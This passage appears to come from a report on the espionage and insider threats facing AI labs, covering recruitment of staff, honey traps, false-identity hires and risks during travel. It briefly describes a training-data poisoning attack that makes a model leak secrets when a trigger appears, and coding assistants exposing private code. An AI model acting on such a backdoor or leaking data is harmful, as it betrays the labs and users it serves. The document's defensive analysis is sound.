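RAND counts six of the vectors as new. Two are former employees and elicitation, in which someone draws out information through seemingly innocent conversation. Three involve watching or listening from outside a building, through a device inside it, or over someone's shoulder. The last is an attack on training data that causes a model to copy or reveal sensitive information when a particular trigger appears.

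The remaining 38 vectors do not exactly match the 2024 list. For example, seduction now has its own entry, and conventional hacking accounts for ten vectors instead of 15. The larger total is therefore a poor measure of how much more exposed ideas are. A better reason for concern is that some methods that were minor threats to weights, such as photographing a whiteboard, may be enough on their own to steal an idea.

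Spies have long gathered information by watching and listening. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which US intelligence did not discover until 1952. Reading a screen takes even less equipment. In experiments reported by the Ponemon Institute in 2016 and cited by RAND, friendly hackers tried to collect sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes.

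AI tools inside the lab add a newer risk. A coding assistant may have permission to read code that the employee using it cannot, so its suggestions can reveal methods from other projects. In 2025, researchers also demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, that let an attacker extract code from private repositories.

Participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every attacker class, from amateurs to the most capable states, and gave similar ratings to other weaknesses in a lab's staff and procedures. RAND lists former employees, social engineering, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised software components among the routes open even to amateurs. The human intelligence rating probably does not apply equally to all seven human vectors, since an amateur with $1,000 is unlikely to train someone and place them in a lab. But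 an amateur can ask questions at a conference, and an employee may answer without realising that the details are secret.

This is why RAND's scale for protecting insights, ISL1 to ISL5, relies so heavily on compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person knows.

### What a stolen idea is worth

One way to value an idea is by how long the field would normally take to make the same improvement. If researchers halve the computing needed for a fixed result every *h* months, an idea that divides that computing by *f* is worth *h* × log₂(*f*) months of average progress. The table below applies this formula to RAND's halving time of eight months and to one of about 4.6 months, which is implied by a later estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that algorithms were improving about sixfold a year.

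| Effect of the idea on computing needed | Value if computing halves every 8 months | Value if efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 10 per cent | 1.2 months | 0.7 months |
| Cuts it by half | 8 months | 4.6 months |
| Cuts it to a tenth | 27 months | 15 months |

These values are rough. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the eight-month figure, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, so an idea that halves the computing needed could be worth anywhere in that range on that data alone. Both rates are also averages over many improvements, including ones that labs published. A single idea may help only very large models, or add little to a system that already uses a similar technique.

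Faster progress reduces the number of months an idea is worth, but not the money it saves on a particular training run. An idea that halved the computing needed for a run as expensive as Gemini Ultra's would save almost $100 million, and the developer could save again on later models for as long as the idea remained useful.

A research idea that saves computing power matters most to a developer that cannot buy enough chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. A lab that can expand at that pace can make up for a missing idea by using more computing power, but a developer subject to export controls may not be able to.

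### Reasons to put the value lower

A written method leaves out much of what its inventors know, such as which settings make training unstable or how to tell early that a run is failing. A thief also needs the computing resources to use it. RAND presents DeepSeek as a company that offset limited computing partly through better algorithms, yet analysts have put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported spending on computing for its V3 model covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

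This objection applies strongly to a small group that steals a method for training a frontier model from scratch. It is weaker for techniques that improve an existing model, because a thief can apply them cheaply to a model that is free to download. It is also weaker for a state or large company that already has the computing power and engineers, which may have most of the practical skill and lack only one piece of information.

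The value of a stolen idea depends partly on how soon competitors would have found it themselves. RAND accepts that some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may give one for years. Products can also reveal ideas. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, competitors learned that the approach worked. DeepSeek published its own, R1, in January 2025. But a change to how a lab cleans its training data may leave no visible sign in the finished model, so rivals could take much longer to discover it. Theft can also spare them from repeating experiments that failed.

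The most difficult objection is that a thief gains little by stealing what will soon be available anyway. Just Security estimates that the leading American models are only about seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors, many of which anyone can download. But with a gap that small, one good idea could make a large difference. If the whole gap came from weaker algorithms, then at RAND's rate of progress the Chinese developers would need about 1.8 times as much computing as the leaders for the same result, and a stolen idea that halved computing would more than close the gap. At Epoch's rate they would need about 2.8 times as much, and the same idea would remove roughly two-thirds of the seven-month lag.

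The lag also reflects chips, data and money, so these figures are upper estimates of what one such idea could do. Together, the objections suggest that most stolen ideas would save most thieves weeks or a few months. The greatest loss would come if a capable rival short of computing power obtained a recent, well-hidden idea.

### Ideas that leave when people change jobs

A rival can obtain much of the missing practical skill by hiring the person who has it. This is usually legal. US trade secret law protects specific confidential information but does not stop people from using the general skill and experience they gained in a job. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

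Researchers move between American and Chinese companies as well as within each country. In 2025 Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, and Wu Yonghui went from Google to ByteDance. These were ordinary career moves, and neither implies wrongdoing. Yao was the first author of the paper on ReAct, a technique in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching for information. RAND includes ReAct among its examples of insights, but Tencent did not need to hire Yao to learn about it because the paper was public. Employers value experienced researchers largely for their judgement in choosing the next project and making it work.

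Trade secret law is harder to apply to what a person remembers than to files they copy. Someone who knows that a certain mix of data improved a model may regard this as part of their expertise, while their former employer regards it as a trade secret. RAND warns that former employees may not recognise that some of what they know is proprietary. A confidentiality agreement can forbid them to share it, but their former employer is unlikely to find out if they use it to reject a bad proposal in a meeting at a new job.

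A lab has more evidence to show a court when it believes that someone copied files. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential material about xAI's technology before he left. Neither the lawsuit nor the engineer's choice of employer proves the allegations.

The following month xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the former employees to take secrets, or that the employees used any secrets at OpenAI. An employer that can show someone copied its files may therefore still struggle to show that the new company was involved. Without any files, it would have to show that an idea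 came from a former employee's memory and not from the new company's own research.

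## How lab employees are recruited or pressured

Employees who change jobs may take ideas to a rival unasked, but a foreign intelligence service usually has to find an employee willing to pass them on, or frighten one into doing so. China gets most of the attention, but IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that a *New York Times* investigation, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, also named Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as threats to American AI companies.

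### The recruitment cycle

Counterintelligence agencies, which try to catch or thwart foreign spies, teach staff that recruitment tends to follow a cycle. The stages have different names in different briefings, but their order is much the same.

- **Choosing a target.** The recruiter looks for people who have access to the information or may get it later. Networking sites, conference programmes and the author lists of research papers make this easy in AI.
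- **Assessing.** The recruiter finds out what the person wants, resents or worries about. Most of the questions sound like small talk.
- **Befriending.** The recruiter builds a relationship, often under a false identity, around a shared hobby or a professional interest. Early favours are harmless, such as a paid summary of public information.
- **Asking.** The requests move on to something confidential. Some recruiters admit whom they work for, while others let the employee go on believing that the client is a consultancy.
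- **Keeping.** The recruiter pays, reassures and arranges a private way to communicate. If the employee wants to stop, the recruiter can turn the earlier payments into a threat.

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China, did much of his recruiting online. He set up a fake consulting company, advertised jobs and received more than 400 CVs, about 90 per cent of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances. His Chinese contacts wanted to know whether a target was unhappy at work or short of money. He paid some of the people he found to write reports, without telling them that the reports were for the Chinese government. One US Army officer received about $2,000 for a paper on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China.

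Staff briefings concentrate on the first three stages of recruitment because the employee has usually done nothing wrong yet and can report the contact without being punished. An employee who has taken money for confidential information has a reason to stay silent.

The cycle describes how a professional recruiter works, but many spies decided to spy before they met one. Katherine Herbig's study for the US Defense Department, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), found that two-thirds of the Americans who had spied since 1990 were volunteers. Her figures cover a few dozen people who were caught, most of whom had access to government secrets, so the share at technology companies may differ. Even so, a lab that trains staff only to recognise approaches from strangers would miss a colleague who contacts a foreign government unprompted.

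A person in regular contact with an intelligence service may pass on useful details without ever agreeing to work for it. Current and former US officials and China analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang Had Ties to China's Intelligence Network* said that China's intelligence services had become so large and opportunistic that it was hard to distinguish recruited agents from unwitting sources.

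### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

Security trainers often sum up the motives for spying with the mnemonic MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion and ego. Others list the motives differently. Horace Frank, a former assistant chief of the Los Angeles Police Department who oversaw intelligence, named "sex, money, ego and ambition" in the Los Angeles Times' *How China created a spy network in California* (2026).

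Money appears in many court cases, partly because bank records make payments easier to prove than feelings. It explains less than its first place on the list suggests. Herbig found that 80 per cent of the American spies active since 1990 received no payment. Debt is also very common among people who never steal anything, so a lab learns little from knowing that an engineer has a large loan.

Ideology includes loyalty to another country as well as political belief. Ana Montes, for example, spied for Cuba because she sympathized with its cause. Herbig found that divided loyalties had become a more common motive since 1990. That finding covers only people who did spy, so it can't be used to estimate how many people with foreign relatives or a second passport would do so, and the overwhelming majority never do.

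Coercion is harder to count because an employee who gave in to a threat and the person who made it both have strong reasons to hide it, so the known cases may be a small part of the total. In a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, Randy Watt, whose company sells security assessments to businesses, said that intruders may want personal secrets for blackmail as well as technical information. He also claimed that for every spy a company catches there are half a dozen more, but he gave no data for that ratio.

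The evidence on ego as a motive comes largely from interviews with spies in prison. Project Slammer, a study by the US intelligence agencies, reported in 1990 that they tended to see themselves as special and their situation as unsatisfactory. A recruiter can use this by praising an employee whose manager doesn't praise them. But these interviews leave out colleagues who felt just as undervalued and stole nothing. The prisoners were also explaining their conduct after the fact, and may have preferred some explanations to others.

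The four categories therefore describe known cases better than they predict new ones. Most spies have more than one motive, and the motive may change once the work begins. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal, Randy Burkett also criticised MICE as too crude a guide to recruitment and turned instead to the psychologist Robert Cialdini's research on persuasion. People feel obliged to return a favour, for example, and like to act consistently with what they have already done. These tendencies help to explain why an employee who has written two harmless reports may agree to write a third that isn't harmless. Because nearly everyone has them, they are worth covering in training but don't help to identify suspects.

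### The critical path to an insider act

A second model describes how a person comes to harm their employer over time. Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set it out in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), drawing on past cases of espionage, sabotage and other insider acts. It has four elements:

1. A predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules, serious difficulty in getting on with others, or contacts who encourage wrongdoing.
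2. Stress, which may be personal, professional or financial.
3. Troubling behaviour that other people can see, for instance threats, repeated security violations or unexplained travel.
4. A poor response by the organisation, which may ignore the behaviour or react so harshly that it makes the grievance worse.

Suppose an engineer with a record of ignoring security rules is passed over for promotion during a divorce. He begins to download documents from projects he doesn't work on, and a colleague tells his manager. The manager may do nothing, or may fire him immediately, while his accounts still work. The lab would be safer than in either case if someone reduced his access while talking to him and checking the downloads.

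The model's main advantage over MICE is that a lab can act on two of its elements, the visible behaviour and the employer's response. But the evidence for both models has the same weakness. Investigators who look back through a spy's life will nearly always find a source of stress and some behaviour that now seems suspicious, and hindsight makes both look more significant than they did at the time. To test the model properly, researchers would have to follow a group of employees and compare those who went on to steal with those who did not. Because theft is so rare, the group would have to be very large.

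The rarity of theft also limits how well any checklist can predict it. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom will steal something important. An excellent checklist based on the critical path might identify four of the five and wrongly flag only 5 per cent of everyone else. It would still flag about 250 innocent people, so fewer than 2 in 100 of those flagged would be thieves. A lab can reasonably use such a list to decide whom to offer help or whose unusual downloads to review first, but it cannot treat a match as evidence of guilt. Employees who think the lab does so may hide a debt or a mental health problem they would otherwise have reported.

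The model fits someone whose grievance builds slowly much better than someone who joined the company to steal, because a planted insider has good reason to appear calm, helpful and free of debt.

### Job offers and talent programmes

A job offer gives a stranger a good reason to ask detailed questions about someone's work. Officers of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, pose as headhunters or business contacts to approach people abroad, according to Hindustan Times. Yadav reports in *'Fake jobs, consulting gigs'* that in June 2026 the FBI seized about 13 websites it linked to suspected Chinese agents. The sites offered fake jobs and consulting work to people with current or past US security clearances.

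The methods the FBI listed in that case are also warning signs. The supposed employers paid large sums for research reports, moved conversations to Telegram and other encrypted apps, and pressed for "exclusive" or "insider" information. They also used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. The targets were people with access to government secrets, not lab employees, but a fake consultancy could send the same message to an AI researcher. Genuine firms also pay specialists to talk to investors, so an invitation to a paid call doesn't show whether the caller is genuine. The call becomes suspicious if the questions move from the industry in general to unpublished work at the researcher's lab.

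TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware* reports that the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center has warned start-ups about international pitch competitions backed by Chinese investors. Contestants often have to hand over personal details and intellectual property to enter.

Talent programmes are government schemes that attract researchers from abroad. They may offer a salary, research funds and laboratory space in return for bringing knowledge home. Joining one is not in itself theft, but there is a risk when an applicant has little to offer except an employer's secrets. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, applied to a Chinese government-sponsored "talent plan" while starting his own company, according to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*. In his application, he claimed that his product would help China match international levels of computing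 infrastructure. A US jury convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026.

Ding applied to the programme himself, so a recruiter may not have had to persuade him. Such a programme can work like a public advertisement. Employees learn from it that someone will pay for their knowledge, and they decide for themselves whether to break the law.

### Paid access at Twitter

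Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships for the Middle East, where he dealt with prominent people in the region. Prosecutors said he gave Saudi Arabia private information about users who criticised the kingdom, in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their evidence included a luxury watch from a Saudi official and later payments to a relative's bank account in Lebanon. A jury found him guilty in 2022, and he received a 42-month prison sentence, according to Mint. Prosecutors also charged a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, who had left for Saudi Arabia before they brought the case.

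A foreign government may want information about a company's users rather than its technology. In this case, the Saudis wanted information about critics, and Abouammo did not have to be an engineer to provide it. AI labs hold records of what their users ask, which can be at least as private as a Twitter account. Staff who handle those records may earn far less than leading researchers, so a bribe of this size would tempt more of them than researchers.

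### Honey traps

A honey trap uses romance or sex to get information from someone or gain a hold over them. In 2026 a woman began talking to an engineer from Google's AI division in a New York gym. She said she came from a town near his hometown in California and liked climbing, as he did. He turned down her invitation to dinner. The next day he met her again near his hotel, became suspicious and told Google's security team, who later told him she was very probably a spy. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google* gives this account, drawn from the *New York Times* investigation.

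If the security team was right, the woman had already assessed the engineer before she spoke to him. She might have found his home town and hobbies on a social media page. But the public account includes no arrest, no name for the woman and no explanation of how Google reached its conclusion. Two coincidences would not convince a court, but they were enough to justify telling the security team, and the engineer lost nothing by doing so. A member of that team said suspected honey traps had nearly doubled in a year.

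Courts have confirmed honey traps. Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine who guarded the American embassy in Moscow in the 1980s, began a relationship with a Soviet woman who worked there. She introduced him to a supposed uncle, who was a KGB officer. The officer asked Lonetree for information about the embassy and its staff, and Lonetree provided it. A US court-martial convicted him of espionage in 1987.

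Claims that such operations are now common in Silicon Valley have much weaker support. In a report by *The Times* of London, summarized by TechSpot, James Mulvenon, the chief intelligence officer of Pamir Consulting, said that he was receiving large numbers of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from young Chinese women. Some of these could come from intelligence services, but romance fraudsters and spammers send similar messages. A former counterintelligence officer in the same report described a Russian agent who married an American aerospace employee. The account may well be true, but one case doesn't show how common such marriages are. Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California, San Diego, warned in the *Los Angeles Times* that the United States risked a "witch hunt" that drives innocent scientists to China.

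The most prominent recent allegation concerns Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs chips that AI labs use. He has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. US intelligence believes that she was in contact with China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 to autumn 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026). But US officials reportedly told congressional staff that they had found no evidence that Beijing directed her to spy on him, and no indication that she provided significant intelligence, though new information could change this assessment. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that account, which Reuters could not verify, according to The Korea Times' *US finds no evidence China directed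 executive to spy on Nvidia CEO* (2026). The ministry had asked her for information, which Chinese law compels people to provide, as NDTV's *Love, Not China, Was Behind Alice Huang's Affair With Jensen Huang* reports, and US officials disagree about whether her contacts make her a spy. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "groundless" in Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied for him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The board said that his return posed no national security risk, but its own investigation continues, according to Mint's *Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as CEO amid China 'spy' affair row*. At a closed House session on 1 December and a public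 Senate hearing two days later, he testified that he had not believed she was a spy. He also told senators that he did not believe he had given her sensitive information, according to The Korea Times' *US senators grill Nvidia CEO over affair with alleged Chinese spy* (2026). Neither session produced a finding on whether espionage took place. Senators told Nvidia to preserve its records and signalled that they would subpoena its directors, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*.

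### What labs tell their staff

OpenAI has trained its employees with a scenario in which a stranger who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground befriends an OpenAI employee, asks about their work and turns out to be a spy. The *Wall Street Journal* opened its report on the company's security training with this scene, which is easy to mistake for a real incident, but the version carried by Mint gives no evidence that it happened.

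The training also covers honey traps. In one story, foreign spies send a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. When he declines, they send a red-haired woman and then a young man. People familiar with the training said the company wanted employees to understand that the same could happen to them. The story includes no names or dates, which limits its value as evidence.

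OpenAI's leaders have also warned that outsiders might offer money or eavesdrop in cafes. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use laptop privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited a cleaner. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about outsiders. Hiding the logo makes it harder for a stranger to choose a target, while the other precautions mostly limit what a stranger can learn without recruiting anyone.

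These warnings take little effort, and the gym case shows that an employee can respond sensibly to a suspicious approach. But training about strangers addresses only part of the risk. In October 2026, after OpenAI had begun giving these warnings, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on a charge of secretly recording in a company meeting room. Key4biz reports that he has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have said they have no evidence that he acted for a foreign government.

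### False identities at hiring

An outsider can get hired under a false name instead of recruiting an employee. The best evidence that this works comes from North Korea, which has placed large numbers of remote IT workers in foreign companies. The worker applies under a real American's stolen identity. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop, connects it to the internet at home and lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees an American IP address.

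Christina Chapman kept such laptops in her house in Arizona. She pleaded guilty to her part in a scheme that used 68 stolen identities to get work at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. The companies included a Silicon Valley technology firm and an aerospace manufacturer. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

The security company KnowBe4 described how it hired one of these workers in 2024. The applicant passed four video interviews, and the background check found no problem because the identity belonged to a real person. The photograph was a stock image altered with AI. The company noticed the deception only when the laptop it had sent the new hire began loading malware soon after it arrived. KnowBe4 trains other companies to recognise social engineering, so a lab should not assume that its own recruiters would have done better.

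The North Korean scheme exists mainly to earn wages for the government, so it is a poor guide to how often states try to plant thieves in AI labs. But the workers can still steal what they find. In a case announced in June 2025, US prosecutors said that someone in the scheme had opened export-controlled technical files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

Meeting new staff in person and checking their documents makes it much harder for someone to get hired under a false identity, but it reveals little about anyone who applies under their own name. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells tools for detecting insider risk, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the usual approach is to verify someone's identity and then trust what they do. This can miss a threat that develops later. Identity checks can also fail, as the North Korean cases show.

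### Intimidation

Employees can also face threats. Key4biz, citing the *New York Times*, reports that in October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of following and intimidating a woman who worked for Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Investigators say he was acting on the Russian government's instructions to frighten Palantir's staff because of the company's support for Ukraine. The arrest does not prove what the man did or that Russia was involved.

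According to the investigators, the purpose was to make people afraid of working at Palantir, not to obtain its secrets. But someone who can follow an employee to frighten her could also demand information from her, and a firewall would not protect her from either. AI companies that work with armed forces or take a public position in a conflict may expose their staff to similar pressure, including staff without access to secrets.

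A government can pressure some lab employees from abroad by threatening their relatives. Frontier labs employ many foreign nationals, and some have parents or children in countries whose security services can summon, question or detain those relatives. China's Ministry of State Security also closely monitors Chinese citizens overseas, partly through the messaging service WeChat, according to Hindustan Times. An employee whose relatives are threatened may be loyal to the lab and still have to choose between its secrets and their safety. They may also hesitate to ask the lab for help if they expect to lose their access or job as a result.

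## What can happen to AI researchers when they travel

A foreign agent who threatens a lab employee in San Francisco is committing a crime and has to act in secret. If the employee flies to the country the agent works for, officials there can question them, search their luggage and stop them from leaving, and local law may allow all of this. The best-documented laws and cases concern China, but many other states, including the United States, can also search a traveller's phone.

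### Why a home state has the strongest hold

A state has the most power over its own citizens. It issues their passports and can refuse to let them leave, and other governments have little standing to object. Suppose a Chinese citizen has worked as an engineer in California for ten years and has a green card. If the police in Beijing question her, the US embassy has no right to visit her, because consular protection depends on citizenship, not residence.

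US citizenship would give her some protection. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who analysed China's newest travel rules, explain that China does not recognise dual nationality, and that a citizen who settles abroad and acquires another nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality. She would then enter China as a foreigner. But if she still has a Chinese identity card or household registration, her records won't match, and officials who notice may ask questions. Her parents may also still live in Chengdu, and her US citizenship would not protect them.

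Many AI researchers in the United States have ties of this kind. Figures from the think tank MacroPolo, quoted in UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, suggest that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working there come from China and 37 per cent from the United States. MacroPolo classifies researchers by where they took their first degree, so the 38 per cent is not a count of Chinese citizens, and it does not measure anyone's loyalty. It gives a rough idea of how many people a lab would affect by restricting visits to China.

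### The invitation and the visa

Most invitations to speak abroad are genuine, but a deceptive one can look identical because a real university may send it. Some applicants for Chinese visas need a written invitation from a person or organisation in China, and the inviter is liable for its accuracy under the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012). Order 841, a State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026, repeats that duty. It also allows immigration officers to ask for documents and "electronic data" to check why someone wants to come, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

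The authorities learn from a visa application who the traveller is, who invited them and when they will arrive, which is enough to plan an approach before the plane lands. In China, foreigners may only do things that fit the stated purpose of their stay, so a researcher who enters as a tourist and then agrees to give a seminar may have broken the law, even if the host suggested it. A traveller who makes a false statement on the application can also be banned from entering the country for one to five years.

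To reduce these risks, a researcher can contact the host through the institution's own website, find out who is paying, and apply for the visa that matches the real programme. The lab should also see the slides before the researcher accepts the invitation, because speakers who have to decide on the spot what is secret will sometimes get it wrong, particularly when the audience asks good questions.

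### The Xu Yanjun case

In March 2017, an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati received a LinkedIn request from an official at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The engineer had moved from China to the United States in 2003 for graduate study, according to a press account archived by News Sniffer. The university invited him for an "exchange" and offered to pay for his travel.

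*Criminal Complaint* (Hull, 2018), written by the FBI agent on the case, describes what happened next. In May the official asked the engineer to report on the special materials in GE's engines, focusing on highly technical topics. The engineer flew to China on 25 May and gave his talk on 2 June. During the visit the official introduced him to a man who called himself Qu Hui and claimed to work for a provincial science association. The two had meals together before and after the talk. Qu was really Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the Ministry of State Security.

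The engineer received $3,500 on top of his expenses. Afterwards he asked the university to delete every copy of his presentation, which contained details of GE's engines, and sent an edited version to replace it. He could not check whether the university deleted the original.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* makes clear that the FBI took over the engineer's correspondence with Xu after the trip and posed as him, although Hull's affidavit describes the engineer as exchanging the messages. In January 2018 Xu asked for information on "system specification, design process". He received a two-page GE document, which the company had approved as bait, and sent back a list of questions about fan blades. When "the engineer" warned him that some of the answers were commercial secrets, Xu said they would discuss it in person.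 In February he asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer and explained how to make one.

Xu then arranged to meet the engineer in Europe and look through the files there. He said on the phone that there was no need to hurry, because if they were going to do business together, "this won't be the last time". He travelled to Belgium on 1 April with cash and photographs of the engineer, and police arrested him.

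In November 2021 a US jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence (U.S. Department of Justice) and rejected his arguments again in an amended opinion in August 2024 (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2024). President Biden granted him clemency that November as part of a prisoner exchange with China, so he served only a small part of his sentence.

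The convictions were for attempts and conspiracies, so they do not establish that China obtained GE's fan-blade technology. No one threatened the engineer. Until January, nearly everything that happened to him would have been normal on an academic visit, and AI researchers often make such visits.

### Questions and device searches at the border

China's border inspectors may examine the belongings of people who enter or leave, on grounds of national security or border management. Separately, Article 25 of the Counter-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023, allows Ministry of State Security officers to inspect the electronic devices of individuals and organisations if a senior state security official at city level or above approves. Rules that took effect on 1 July 2024 normally require a written inspection notice, but in an urgent case officers can get approval and inspect the device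 on the spot. When the rules caused alarm abroad, the ministry replied that they concerned people and organisations connected with espionage, and that its officers would not check ordinary passengers' phones.

The United States and the United Kingdom also give border officers wide powers. A 2018 directive from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) distinguishes a basic search, in which an officer scrolls through a phone by hand, from an advanced search, in which the officer connects equipment to the phone to copy or analyse its contents. In the UK, Schedule 3 to the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 allows officers to question travellers to find out whether they are involved in hostile activity for another state.

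| | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a device search | Counter-espionage work, with a senior official's approval | None for a basic search; reasonable suspicion of an offence, or a national security concern, for an advanced one | None needed to stop and question someone about hostile state activity |
| Copying data | State security officers may collect evidence | Allowed in an advanced search | Allowed |
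| If the traveller refuses | Obstructing officers can lead to detention | A citizen can still enter but may lose the device for a time; CBP may turn a foreign visitor away | Refusal is an offence, and officers can detain the person for up to six hours |

In the 2024 financial year, CBP searched about 47,000 devices while processing more than 420 million travellers, or roughly one search for every 9,000 people. Officers do not choose devices at random, so this average is a much less reliable guide to an AI researcher's risk than to a tourist's.

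A phone or laptop may hold unpublished results, years of messages and the names of everyone on a project. If it is unlocked and still logged in, it may also give access to the lab's systems. Under the CBP directive, officers must not look at data stored only on remote servers, but travellers abroad cannot count on every country's officers to observe such a limit. The surest protection is to leave the usual devices at home. Encryption helps while a device is switched off, unless its owner has given up the password.

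### Hotels and meetings

Hotels in China have to register foreign guests and pass their details to the police. Many other countries have similar rules. These rules serve ordinary policing, but they also let a security service find out where a visitor is staying without following them.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Xu worked with ministry colleagues to hack or copy computers in hotel rooms while the ministry took the owners to dinner. In 2013, he also directed a recruited employee at a French engine manufacturer's plant in China to put malware on the laptop of a French colleague who often visited. The aim was to get into the company's network in France.

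Hull summarised messages from 2014 in which Xu also planned to find people in China who could read technical material he was bringing back and then review the seminar that a recruited expert was going to give. A visiting AI researcher may likewise face questioners who have already studied the subject.

Taking a laptop to dinner makes its data harder to copy, but travelling with a laptop that holds nothing valuable is safer. Two colleagues travelling together can watch each other's belongings and interrupt if one of them starts to reveal too much. They can also agree in advance on what they will not discuss, which is easier than improvising a refusal to someone they have just spent a pleasant evening with.

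### When officials ask for help

Officials may ask a visitor about their work. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help, and Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for people who obstruct them. The text does not exempt citizens who live abroad.

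The text of Article 7 does not go as far as Western officials often suggest when they cite it as proof that any Chinese citizen can be made to spy. The law does not say that a citizen must steal from a foreign employer, and it requires intelligence agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. Still, a Chinese researcher is unlikely to win an argument with intelligence officers about what "in accordance with law" means, and she knows that the same state decides whether she can fly back to her job.

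Article 7 does not apply to foreign citizens, but the Counter-Espionage Law does. Since 2023 its definition of espionage has covered obtaining documents, data and other materials "related to national security and interests", as well as state secrets. The phrase is broad enough that a visitor could fall under suspicion for asking Chinese colleagues how many chips their lab has. Officials would then have a reason to detain the visitor, and could offer to drop the matter in return for cooperation.

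A lab can make some demands pointless by turning off an employee's remote access during the trip, so that the employee can truthfully say they cannot open the files. No technical measure protects what they remember. The employee can ask for a consular officer, if entitled to one, and should avoid signing anything they do not understand. It also helps if they know beforehand that the lab will support them when they report what happened, including anything they gave away.

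### Pressure through relatives

Officials can also put pressure on travellers through their families. In 2018 two American siblings, Victor and Cynthia Liu, went to China with their mother to visit a sick grandfather. Police detained the mother, and the authorities barred the siblings from leaving. Their father, a former bank executive, was wanted in a large fraud case, and the siblings said China was holding them to make him return. They got home in September 2021, after more than three years.

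The case did not involve technology, and China maintained that the siblings were themselves under investigation. Even so, US citizenship did not protect two young people whose father was wanted by the Chinese state.

Labs have few good ways to counter pressure on employees' relatives. They can keep the names of people on sensitive projects out of public view, which makes it harder to work out whose relatives are worth threatening. They can also pay for legal advice and give employees someone to call in confidence.

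### Leaving the country

An exit ban is a state order that stops a named person from leaving the country. Under a 2012 law, China can stop foreigners who are suspects in a criminal case, who owe wages to workers, or whom a court has barred from leaving because of an unsettled civil case. Other laws can add grounds, and the Counter-Espionage Law adds suspected spying. Wikiwand's *Exit bans in China*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article, reports that a 2026 change extended the bans to foreigners suspected of moving supply chains out of the country. That change would concern a manufacturer's executives more than an AI researcher.

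In the summer of 2025, China barred Chenyue Mao, a managing director at the US bank Wells Fargo, from leaving the country. She was originally from Shanghai and based in Atlanta. The bank suspended all employee travel to China, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Halts China Travel After Banker’s Exit Blocked* (2025). On 21 July the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the ban. Its spokesman, quoted in Wang's *Wells Fargo bank official barred from exiting China* (2025), said that she was involved in a criminal case and "has an obligation to cooperate with the investigation".

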